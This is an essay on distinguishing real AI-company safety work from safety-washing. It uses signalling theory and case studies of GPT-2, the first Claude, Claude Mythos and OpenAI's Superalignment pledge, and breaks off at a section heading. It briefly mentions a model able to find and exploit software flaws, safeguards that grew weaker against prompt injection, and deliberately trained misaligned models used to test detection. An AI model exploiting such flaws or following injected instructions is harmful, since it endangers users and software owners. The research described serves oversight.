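# Telling genuine safety work from safety-washing in what AI companies publish

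## What safety-washing means and what makes a marker informative

Safety-washing is the practice of presenting work or conduct as making AI safer when it does little for safety and mainly improves a company's image. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a handful of other companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They publish a great deal about safety, including research papers, safety frameworks (policies on which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do when a model has them), system cards (reports on tests and safeguards that accompany a new model) and risk reports (assessments of the overall catastrophic risk from a company's models). Critics accuse these companies of safety-washing and say that much of what they publish mainly serves their reputations, while defenders see the real work of people under commercial pressure.

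Outsiders have few sources of information about AI companies' safety work besides what the companies publish. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published safety grades for nine AI companies. Seven outside reviewers scored them on 37 indicators. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers worked largely from public policies, research, press reports and the companies' own disclosures. The institute also sent a survey, which Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. A company's grade therefore depends a good deal on what it chooses to publish, so anyone who uses such grades needs some idea of when a publication is evidence of genuine safety work.

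### Where the word comes from

By the 17th century, "whitewashing" had come to mean hiding faults. The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in 1986 to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake while saving on laundry. "Ethics washing" came later, as technology companies set up ethics charters and boards. Google announced an outside advisory council on AI on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, after critics inside and outside the company attacked its membership. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) described how "ethics" had become a weapon in arguments for deregulation and self-regulation, but also warned against the opposite error of scorning ethics because companies misuse the word. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, the philosopher Edward Harcourt defines ethics washing as seeming to take a worry about AI seriously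 and then dismissing it with a meaningless seal of approval, like a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor.

The best-known statement of the safety version is *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. It begins with a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. Scholl wrote that Chevron spends little on the land and many millions on television advertisements about it. As AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people actually want) attracts more money and attention, more people will have a reason to make their projects look more useful to it than they are. Scholl did not claim that washing does no good. The hotel signs probably help the environment a little, and some hoteliers are surely sincere.

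Scholl introduced the term with the example of a new company that planned to train AI models to operate all software with a programming interface, and that called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project did more harm than good, but admitted in a footnote to knowing nothing about it beyond the marketing copy on the company's website.

Scholl may not have been first, either. A commenter, jacquesthibs, recalled hearing "safety-washing" often while working on AI ethics in 2018. Scholl had searched Google and the forum before posting and found little, but jacquesthibs thought most of the talk had taken place on Twitter and Slack. The pun is obvious enough that several people could have come up with it independently.

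The word has since spread to other targets. Richard Ren and colleagues used it in 2024 for benchmarks that pass as safety tests while mostly measuring general ability. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) applied it to the British government's summit at Bletchley Park. Writing from the viewpoint of safety engineers, the writer objected that the prime minister had sought advice on safety from Elon Musk, who in the writer's view had ignored his own safety engineers at Tesla and Twitter.

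### Four accusations under one name

People who use the word can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may have no bearing on the others.

The plainest form of safety-washing is deliberate deceit, in which a company makes safety claims it knows are false. Uljan Sharka, who founded and runs the European AI company Domyn, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of this in September 2026. VandeHei (2026), in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*, quotes the charge as "a big lie that is driving an unreasonable conversation". Sharka competes with both companies, which is a reason to ask for documents, though it doesn't make the charge false. To prove deceit, an accuser has to show what people knew at the time, which usually takes internal messages, testimony or a lawsuit.

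A company can also adopt a policy in good faith and then not follow it. Organisation scholars call this gap between policy and practice "decoupling". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, keeps a public dashboard of changes to AI companies' safety policies and of what it considers violations. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that commitments tend to give way when they conflict with releasing a model, and discusses OpenAI's February 2026 release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex under the heading "Evading the rules". In a cruder form, there is no practice behind the policy at all. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, calls this "trustwashing" and gives the example of an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits to back it. Readers can establish decoupling by comparing the text of the promise with a record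 of what the company did, without knowing the company's intentions.

Some work is sincere and follows the policy exactly but has little to do with the risk. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued that scholars' interest in the gap between policy and practice had obscured a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends. They expect that when an organisation must monitor and evaluate an activity without a clear view of whether it serves its goal, the organisation's internal structures will grow more complex, its reforms will never end, and resources will be diverted from its core goals. AI safety fits that description well, because nobody can yet measure how much a given test or policy lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

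One commenter on Scholl's post, MathiasKB, described this from experience. MathiasKB had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, and later concluded that the real aim had been to do something that looked like a contribution, with only a strained account of how it would lead to safe AI. Many colleagues seemed to MathiasKB to be making the same mistake. The March 2026 post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, which links to *Safetywashing*, makes a similar charge against outside testers such as METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute. It argues that people who wanted to prevent human extinction ended up helping the AI companies.

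The standard defence is that indirect effects can be large. Another commenter, TW123, made this argument in July 2022, citing AI safety research that a billionaire was funding from a cryptocurrency exchange. The billionaire was evidently Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange collapsed four months later. Indirect effects can still be large, but the example shows how hard they are to estimate in advance.

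The subtlest accusation comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. In his version, nobody lies, but researchers at an AI company make reasoning errors that favour the company's finances or reputation. Or the research programme as a whole makes more sense as a product of those incentives than as a neutral response to risk. The bias can be unconscious, and it can be spread over many people, none of whom decided anything improper. The usual comparison is with tobacco companies' scientists, most of whom presumably thought of themselves as honest.

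A defender of the researchers in that argument disliked the comparison. The defender said that many safety researchers at AI companies had worried about AI risk for years before they were hired, and that if their work is useless, the simpler explanation is that they are wrong. If they were knowingly safety-washing, some true believer would have quit and said so in public. The other side answered that nobody had alleged a conscious plot, and that silence is weak evidence, partly because Anthropic had asked people to sign non-disclosure agreements (which the company has said it does not plan to enforce). The two sides disagreed partly about what the word means. One held that safety-washing requires intent, so an accidental case makes no more sense than an accidental first-degree murder. But greenwashing has never required a deliberate plan to deceive, and a charge of skewed incentives is worth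 examining whether or not anyone had one. To support that charge, a critic would look for repeated errors in the same direction, because a single bad paper doesn't show a skew.

### Whether anyone can identify good safety work

A few months after Scholl's post, a commenter on a similar Effective Altruism Forum post objected that outsiders can't objectively say an AI company is doing safety wrong, because the field hasn't agreed on what doing it right would be. By contrast, an outsider can measure a company's carbon emissions or see how a farm treats its animals. Someone who fears human extinction may call work on making a chatbot less sexist a distraction with a safety label, while a researcher who finds the extinction arguments flimsy may consider it the most useful safety work available. The commenter worried that people would use the term "safety-washing" to attack anyone with a different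 research agenda.

That worry has some support, since the accusation also goes the other way. Public Seminar (2024) published the argument that concern with the far future is itself a form of ethics washing, because it lets people avoid present threats to rights, fairness and safety. Each camp can mistake the other's sincere work for washing.

One reply is that greenwashing is less clear-cut than it looks, because it has no agreed definition and experts also dispute what helps the climate. This is true but limited, since tonnes of carbon dioxide are still easier to count than averted catastrophes. Another reply is to use more exact language. Andrew Critch, commenting on Scholl's post, suggested that people who mean the risk of human extinction should say "existential safety". A project on chatbot manners could then not take credit for reducing that risk.

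Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, went further and proposed that researchers attach a questionnaire giving their reasoning and evidence to any paper they claim reduces existential risk. A commenter called Bird Concept compared it to the ethics forms in undergraduate psychology, which students filled in to suit whatever they already planned to do, and predicted that it would push researchers to write about safety even when they had nothing to say. TW123, who worked for Hendrycks, replied that people can exploit vague talk far more easily than a written form, and that a bad written argument at least gives critics something specific to attack. Both could be right, since the form makes claims easier to challenge but doesn't ensure that anyone will challenge them.

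The objection seriously weakens the claim that someone's work is irrelevant to the risk, because that claim depends on a theory of what is relevant. It barely affects an accusation of broken promises. If a company says it will publish a test report with every release and then releases a model without one, people with very different views on AI safety can agree on what happened.

### A close reading of 75 company documents

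In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic construct the idea of safety in public. They used critical discourse analysis, which examines how language makes some arrangements of power seem natural. They searched each company's website for seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation), took the top 25 results for each company, and screened out duplicates, marketing and work by outside authors. The resulting 75 documents, collected by July 2025, comprised 38 blog-style updates, 28 opinion or perspective pieces and 9 help or research documents. Two of the researchers developed a codebook by coding samples independently and comparing the results, and one of them then coded the whole set.

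They distinguish responsibility from accountability, by which they mean the obligation to explain and justify actual harms. Their most useful finding is that the companies wrote freely about responsibility, spreading it over themselves, users, governments and civil society, but were vague about who would face consequences when something went wrong. Google, for instance, urged governments to be cautious about liability for AI systems. Anthropic supported regulation but wanted it "as surgical as possible".

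The companies also presented safety as a process that never finishes (OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab"), which is probably true but also gives them an excuse for future failures. They compared their work to radiation monitoring at nuclear plants and flight tests for new aircraft. They established their authority by naming expert committees and, in OpenAI's case, by arguing that a company has to be at the cutting edge of AI to deal with its effects on society. De and colleagues conclude that the language of partnership can strengthen the companies' control over the subject while limiting outside oversight.

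It is a careful reading, but it cannot settle whether the companies are safety-washing. De and colleagues acknowledge that their method is interpretive and that public documents do not show internal practice. A company that was serious about safety would also write that risks are uncertain, that governments have a role and that its methods will change. Without examples of how a sincere company writes, we can't use these patterns to tell sincere companies from safety-washing ones. Also, 66 of the 75 documents were updates or perspective pieces, which any company can produce easily.

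### How a signal works

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it is equally easy to make whether or not the speaker means it. In the 1970s, Michael Spence proposed looking instead for acts that are harder for people who are bluffing, using job applicants' degrees as his example.

Suppose there are two kinds of AI company. A serious one is trying to reduce the risk, and an unserious one wants only the reputation for doing so. Outsiders cannot tell which is which. A reputation for seriousness is worth $B$ to either of them, in customers, recruits and gentler regulation. Some act, such as letting an outside organisation test a model and publish the results, costs the serious company $c_s$ and the unserious one $c_u$. Each company performs the act if the benefit exceeds its own cost. The serious company therefore goes ahead when $c_s < B$, and the unserious one holds back when $c_u > B$.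 The act separates them only if both conditions hold:

$$c_s < B < c_u$$

If $B$ is larger than both costs, every company performs the act, so nobody learns anything from it. If $B$ is smaller than both, no company performs it.

Letting in an outside tester is riskier for a company that has neglected its safety work than for one that has done it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reputation is worth 10 and a damning report from the tester would mean a loss of 40. A company that has done the work runs a 10% risk of such a report, so its expected loss is 4. A company that has neglected it runs a 50% risk, so its expected loss is 20. Only the first will let the tester in. If the reputation were worth 25, perhaps because of a stock market listing, both would. A redaction right, which is a contractual power to remove material from the tester's report before publication, would push the expected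 loss towards zero for both companies and make the tester's presence much less informative. Expense alone doesn't make a marker informative either, because an advertising campaign costs an honest company as much as a dishonest one.

Real companies do not sort so cleanly, so in practice an act only shifts the odds. The rule for how far is Bayes' theorem:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{act} \mid \text{serious})}{P(\text{act} \mid \text{unserious})}$$

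The table applies it to an observer who starts out thinking it 50% likely that a company is serious. All the rates are invented.

| Act | Serious companies that do it | Unserious companies that do it | Belief if the company does it | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a safety blog post | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Lets an evaluator publish without a veto | 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |

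The figures come from a hypothetical group of 100 serious and 100 unserious companies. Of these, 95 serious companies and 90 unserious ones publish the blog post, so 95 of the 185 that publish it, or 51%, are serious. Forty serious companies and 10 unserious ones let the evaluator work freely, so 40 of those 50, or 80%, are serious. Of the 150 companies that refuse, 60 are serious, or 40%.

Refusal is therefore much weaker evidence than acceptance in this example, because most serious companies refuse too. They might have trade secrets to protect or security worries. By contrast, failing to publish the blog post is a fairly bad sign, while publishing it is almost no evidence either way. Publishing more posts adds little. Ten would raise belief to about 63% if each were independent evidence, but a company whose communications department writes one will write the other nine as well.

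The reader's initial estimate matters too. A sceptic who gives the company a 20% chance of being serious moves only to 50% after seeing it accept an evaluator without keeping a veto, while someone who began at 80% moves to 94%. People can therefore disagree after seeing the same act, but I suspect they more often disagree about the rates themselves, since nobody can look up how many unserious companies would do the same.

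A costly signal is also limited because it shows only that a company means what it says, and a sincere company can still spend its money on safety work that achieves nothing. Markers, the observable acts that a serious company is more likely to perform than one concerned only with its image, therefore help most with charges of deceit and broken policy, somewhat with skewed research, and hardly at all with irrelevance. Markers also become less informative over time. Valentine, another commenter on Scholl's post, traced both greenwashing and safety-washing to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop measuring well once people aim for it. For example, when journalists start praising companies for admitting outside testers, companies gain a reason to arrange testing that only looks independent.

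### Six candidate markers

The most general marker is what a company gives up for safety. It can spend money, accept delays, lose revenue or give someone else power over its decisions. One common scheme sorts these costly signals into four kinds, according to when the sender bears the expense and whether it can recover it. Whatever the company would have spent anyway should be subtracted. Customers won't buy a chatbot that insults them, for example, so money spent on making it polite is only weak evidence that the company cares about safety.

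A claim is checkable if its wording allows it to turn out false, as with a promise to spend a stated share of a budget by a stated date. A company that doesn't intend to keep such a promise has a reason to prefer a vaguer sentence that can never turn out false, such as "We take safety seriously."

Negative results are findings that a method failed, or that the publisher's own product or practice is worse than hoped. An image-conscious company would rather not publish them. But some apparent admissions also make the company look good. For example, a report that a new model is alarmingly good at hacking is both a warning and an advertisement for the model. A finding that the company's own safeguard doesn't work is harder to explain as marketing.

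External access means letting an external evaluator, an organisation outside the company, test the models or review the safety claims. Its value depends on which version of the model the evaluator sees and for how long, who chooses the questions, who pays, and whether the company holds a redaction right.

Follow-through is whether a company does what it said it would once that becomes inconvenient. A clean record can mislead, because a company that promises little has few promises to break. Some organisations avoid writing policies for things they already do, to keep expectations low and stay free to stop.

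The last marker is agreement between public words and private conduct. When a company calls for regulation in public but lobbies against it in private, the private conduct is usually the better guide, because the company did not design it for an audience. This marker is also the hardest to observe, since the evidence tends to come from leaks, lawsuits and lobbying records, often long after the public statement has had its effect.

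## Models held back as too dangerous: GPT-2, Claude and Claude Mythos

Keeping a finished model off the market can cost an AI company more than most other safety measures, if customers would have paid for the model. OpenAI held back GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs of English, in 2019. Anthropic held back the first version of its chatbot Claude in 2022, and in April 2026 it held back Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Such decisions are hard to interpret, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that the model is very good.

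### GPT-2: nine months, and little to lose

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, but the model could also translate, summarise and answer questions in a rudimentary way. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", including misleading news articles, spam and online impersonation. It published a much smaller version instead, as an experiment in responsible disclosure.

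KDnuggets' *Examining the Transformer Architecture* (2019) noted that some critics complained that OpenAI, founded to make AI open to all, was now keeping it closed. Others pointed out that Photoshop had already made fakery easy. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the model, replying that fake media was easier to produce than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth.

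OpenAI kept the full GPT-2 model private for about nine months. According to MIT Technology Review, the version released in February was 8% of the full model's size, and in May OpenAI switched to a "staged release" of increasingly large versions. It released one about a quarter of the full size that spring, one about half the size in August, and the whole model in November. Meanwhile, it gave selected research institutions access to study the risks.

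By August, OpenAI's partners had confirmed that GPT-2 could write text as credible as New York Times articles, and that such text was very hard to detect. But *How to Share Dangerous AI* reported that OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions it had released, and that it knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model. Withholding the model therefore no longer kept it from anyone with the skill and money to copy it. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing those findings, since they made its February warning look overdone.

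OpenAI gave up very little by delaying the full release of GPT-2. It had no commercial product in 2019, so it lost no sales, and the announcement drew far more attention than another research paper would have. Within months OpenAI had set up a company that could take investors' money, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion. There is no evidence that the GPT-2 publicity led Microsoft to invest. But a company that wanted only attention could have delayed its model for the same nine months with as little to lose, so the delay alone is almost no evidence of how serious OpenAI was about safety.

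### The first Claude: a delay over racing

Anthropic held back Claude in 2022 for a different reason. Former OpenAI leaders had founded the company the year before, saying they wanted to put safety first, and it later said it had trained a first version of Claude by the spring of 2022. It feared that launching an impressive chatbot would set off a commercial race in which every company cut corners, so it used Claude for safety research instead. It did not claim that the model itself could do anything terrible.

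OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the AI race began even though Anthropic had held Claude back. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, nearly a year after training it.

Anthropic plausibly gave up a great deal by this delay. It might have released the first hugely popular chatbot and won the investment and public recognition that went to OpenAI. The loss looks temporary now, since The Decoder reported in 2026 that Anthropic had passed OpenAI in valuation. But the loss should be judged by what Anthropic could expect in 2022, when it couldn't be sure of catching up.

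It is less clear that the delay achieved much, since at best it postponed the race by some months. A rumour in AI safety circles holds that OpenAI employees heard about Claude and hurried ChatGPT out in response, though one person who favours this theory gave it only about a 30% chance. Anthropic later became one of the two main competitors in the race it had hoped to avoid. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) opens by observing that the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without the two companies' rivalry.

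### *Decoding Intentions* and its four kinds of cost

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner used the Claude delay as a case in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They asked how policymakers could judge the intentions of governments and companies that build AI. They proposed looking for costly signals, which they defined as statements or actions that will cause the sender political, reputational or financial harm if it backs down.

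They sorted these signals into four kinds, using a scheme from international relations. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that a failure to send credible signals between states can end in war. The last column below applies the scheme to a company holding back a model.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | CSET's example | Example for a withheld model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks a public commitment | A public promise to test AI models | A promise not to release until an outside tester agrees |
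| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Large investments in testing facilities | Cash given to people who repair vulnerable software |
| Installment costs | In the future, for as long as the commitment lasts | Continuing verification of AI systems | Sales lost each month that the model stays private |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but later actions can offset them | Investment in more interpretable models | An expensive safety filter that later makes the model saleable |

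Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as an installment cost. Anthropic had accepted that it might lose future revenue, and they thought it did so to promote better industry norms rather than to recover the money through a larger market share.

That last step is doubtful, because outsiders can see a delay but not the motive for it, and a reputation for restraint can bring in customers. In 2026, PBS described Anthropic as having positioned itself as the "more responsible" AI vendor, and reported a surge of consumer interest after the Trump administration punished the company in a dispute over military use of its models. If caution in 2022 helped to build that reputation, some of the cost was reducible after all, and the delay cost Anthropic less than the lost sales suggest. The delay could still have been sincere, but Anthropic's later acts of restraint need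 stronger evidence of sincerity, because by then the company had seen what the reputation was worth.

The paper contrasted the delay with the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023. Researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks liked the document. But Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought it had largely failed as a sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as a low-key "research preview". The underlying model was already in wide use, which is presumably why OpenAI had not published such detailed tests for it. But competitors panicked, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through its reviews faster. More broadly, the paper argued that people also judge a company by actions it never intended as signals, and that these actions can outweigh a careful document.

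### The quarrel between Altman and Toner

Toner also sat on the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, objected to the paper's praise of a rival. The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI's handling of data at the time. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, Altman phoned Toner to say the paper "could cause problems". She replied that it was merely academic and offered to write an apology to the board, and he accepted her offer. He then emailed OpenAI's executives to say he had reprimanded her.

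Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) reported, citing people familiar with the board's thinking, that Altman then tried to have Toner removed and misrepresented directors' views to one another in the process. They said he claimed in one conversation that the director Tasha McCauley had said "Helen's obviously got to go", which McCauley contested. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that this account "significantly differs" from Altman's recollection. Hetzner's *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024) reported that Toner later accused Altman of lying to other directors to push her out.

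The board fired Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Toner says the directors were already discussing his removal when the quarrel over the paper broke out, so the paper was not the sole cause. A law firm that reviewed the firing for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that his conduct had not required the board to remove him.

Altman reportedly argued that regulators might take criticism from a director as a sign of deeper problems, and he was probably right. A director's criticism was credible because it was inconvenient for OpenAI, whereas praise from the company's own staff would have posed no risk to it. A chief executive who reprimands a director for such criticism makes further criticism less likely, which makes the company's remaining public statements less informative.

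### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Its reason, given in *Project Glasswing* (2026), was that the model could "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Criminals or hostile states with such a model could attack software faster than anyone could repair it.

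Project Glasswing was the plan for using the model defensively in the meantime. Anthropic gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could search their own systems for flaws. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups.

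Anthropic also published a 244-page model card for Mythos, its first for a model it had not put on general sale, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. But participants could buy access once the credits ran out, at $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. By 6 October, six months after the announcement, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models, including a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1.

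In a June 2026 essay on government limits on AI releases, quoted by Willison (2026), Dean Ball argued that a new model earns good margins for only a few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay shortens that period. By that reasoning, holding back Mythos cost Anthropic a lot of money, though the amount is difficult to estimate.

Anthropic's accounts show no obvious financial harm, however. Its annualised revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) more than tripled in the first three months of 2026, reaching $30 billion by the end of March, up from $9 billion, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026). Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that it had reached $47 billion by June. OpenAI executives have suggested that Anthropic's figures are inflated because they include money it must share with Amazon and Google.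 At the March rate, the $4 million in cash was about 70 minutes of revenue, and the $100 million in credits was a little over a day's worth. The credits cost Anthropic less than $100 million because they are valued at the selling price.

The restriction may have cost Anthropic revenue despite its rapid growth, since it might have grown faster still with Mythos on sale. But many customers who couldn't buy Mythos presumably bought an older Claude model instead, and those sales would offset part of the loss. Advisor Perspectives noted that Anthropic had been more cautious than OpenAI about buying computing capacity. If Anthropic lacked the capacity to serve a large new model to everyone, it could not have made some of the sales it seemed to give up.

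### The charge that danger sells

Unlike a car maker's warning about faulty brakes, a warning about an AI model can attract customers, because the dangerous ability is often the one they want to buy. Anthropic itself attributed Mythos's hacking skill to its strength at coding and reasoning. In one announcement, the company both warned of severe consequences for economies and national security and reported the model's record scores on coding tests, so a software company reading about the danger would also learn that Mythos was the best coding model on the market.

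By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares, and this suspicion was common enough that ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what the companies had to gain from their warnings. One suggested answer is regulatory capture, in which the companies giving the warnings shape the rules to suit themselves. In VandeHei's summary, Uljan Sharka, the Domyn chief executive who accused the two companies of lying, believes that the technology has reached a plateau and that the labs train frightening behaviour into their models, then present it as autonomous. On this theory, talk of doom props up their valuations before they list and gives them an excuse for delay while they try to build something that matches the hype. Sharka's evidence was his years of building AI systems, which he described as "digital books" that do what people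 tell them to do. Anthropic and OpenAI answered that their fears come from private tests on models Sharka has never seen. That may be true, but the public would have to trust the companies on the point in dispute.

According to International Business Times' *Mistral CEO Takes Aim at OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, argued that the safety debate obscures failures in how the companies develop and deploy powerful systems. Both he and Sharka sell competing products, and their accusations sound similar. But Sharka thinks the danger is invented, whereas Mensch's charge of negligence makes sense only if there is some real danger.

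Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, doesn't believe that AI threatens humanity's existence, but he offered a test of whether the labs believe it. *Jensen Huang Says if AI Companies Can't Contain Their Models* (Dellinger, 2026) reports his view that labs that can't contain their models shouldn't release them and should be shut down. Huang compared such a lab to a robotaxi company whose car meets a road condition its engineers don't know how to handle. Anthropic partly passes this test with Mythos, because it restricted access to the model (Nvidia was one of the partners that got access). It fails the stricter requirement to shut down, because it went on to build more capable successors.

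### What outsiders could check about Mythos

Claims about software flaws are easier to check than most claims about AI danger because other people can examine the software. Anthropic described three finds in detail. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The third was a chain of flaws in the core of Linux that could turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. The programs' maintainers have fixed all three.

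This counts against Sharka's theory. A technology that had stopped improving would not start finding security holes that experts and automated tools had missed for decades. If Mythos had been a weak model and the press release had exaggerated its danger, more than 50 organisations with access could have found out, including Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic. These organisations aren't perfect witnesses, since Google and Amazon are also investors in Anthropic and part of the $4 million went through the Linux Foundation. The OpenBSD maintainers are better witnesses because they had to decide whether a bug in their own code was real.

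Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for flaws that nobody had yet repaired. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can practically reconstruct the document from the string, but anyone who later receives the document can recompute the string and check that it matches. This let Anthropic commit to particular findings in April without helping attackers, then reveal the details after a repair. In the terms of *Decoding Intentions*, this ties the company's hands, because Anthropic would eventually be embarrassed if a hash had no real flaw behind it. However, a hash doesn't show how serious a flaw is, and outsiders can't use it to confirm anything until the details are released.

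Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned, including the fixes it could disclose, though a count of fixes is hard to interpret.

If maintainers fixed only a small share of the flaws reported to them, many of the reports may have been wrong or trivial, in which case the April claims of thousands of serious flaws were inflated. Or the reports may have been sound, and the maintainers, many of them volunteers, could not keep up. That would make Glasswing look weak as a repair programme but strengthen the case for withholding Mythos, because an attacker with the same model would have thousands of unfixed flaws to choose from. The number of fixes can't show which explanation is right, but the share of reports that maintainers accepted as genuine and serious would be much better evidence.

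The evidence therefore supports a real and unusual ability, and makes an outright lie unlikely. It doesn't establish that Mythos outperforms all but the best human hackers. The OpenBSD flaw let an attacker crash a machine, which is much less serious than taking control of it, and finding a flaw in code is easier than breaking into an actively defended network.

### Telling restraint from promotion

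Lost sales are the most natural test of whether a company held a model back for safety, but they count only if the company could have made them. An outsider would want to know whether it had the computing capacity to serve the model, how many customers bought an older one instead, and whether a rival took business in the meantime. GPT-2 fails this test because there were no sales to lose. The first Claude does best, particularly because Anthropic said little about the model while holding it back, and so gained little publicity from its restraint at the time. With Mythos, Anthropic restricted sales and advertised the model in the same announcement.

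Outside confirmation is worth most when it comes from people who gain nothing from the company's success and can publish what they find. It also has to address the danger itself. GPT-2's partners confirmed that the model wrote convincing prose, which was never really in doubt, but the worry was that people would use it to deceive others on a large scale.

Conditions for release are the easiest of these for a company to provide, and all three decisions were weak on them. OpenAI at first gave no schedule for releasing the full GPT-2, and later planned to release it unless the smaller versions caused trouble. Anthropic released Claude after a competitor had launched something similar, which makes sense if it feared starting a race but not if it feared misuse, since a second dangerous product doesn't make the first one safer. For models as capable as Mythos, Anthropic said it first needed better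 safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and that it would try them out on a less risky model. That order is reasonable, but Anthropic set no threshold and named no outside judge, so it could declare the condition met whenever it liked. It could have made a stricter promise by stating what share of attacks the safeguards had to stop and who would run the test.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5, a successor to Claude Mythos, and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Anthropic had disclosed the decline quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. Prompt injection is not the misuse that Anthropic had promised to guard against, so the decline doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its condition. A numerical threshold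 would have made it clear whether the condition was met.

A release condition also covers only customers. A company that keeps a model from the public can still use it internally. Two AI researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Restricting sales removes much of the risk that a criminal will misuse the model, but less of the risk from what the model might do on its own, because the company's own staff may be running it with fewer protections than a paying customer would get.

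## A promise of computing power: OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to learning to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ten months later it dissolved the team at the centre of that effort, and people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything near 20%. The promise turned out to be almost impossible to check, even though a numerical pledge of resources looks easier to judge than a decision to withhold a model.

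### The pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warned that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. The usual methods for controlling a model's behavior rely on people judging its answers, which they won't be able to do for a system much smarter than they are. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problem.

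The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then run it on a vast scale to do most of the remaining research. To check whether the system could be trusted, the team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them. All of this needed a great deal of compute, the processing power that specialised chips provide for training and running models.

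Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted Leike as saying "20% of compute is not a small amount" and reported that most of OpenAI's existing alignment team had joined the new one.

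OpenAI also used the announcement to recruit machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment. A large supply of chips strongly attracts such people, so the pledge was valuable to OpenAI as soon as it appeared, before the company had spent anything.

### Refused requests and resignations

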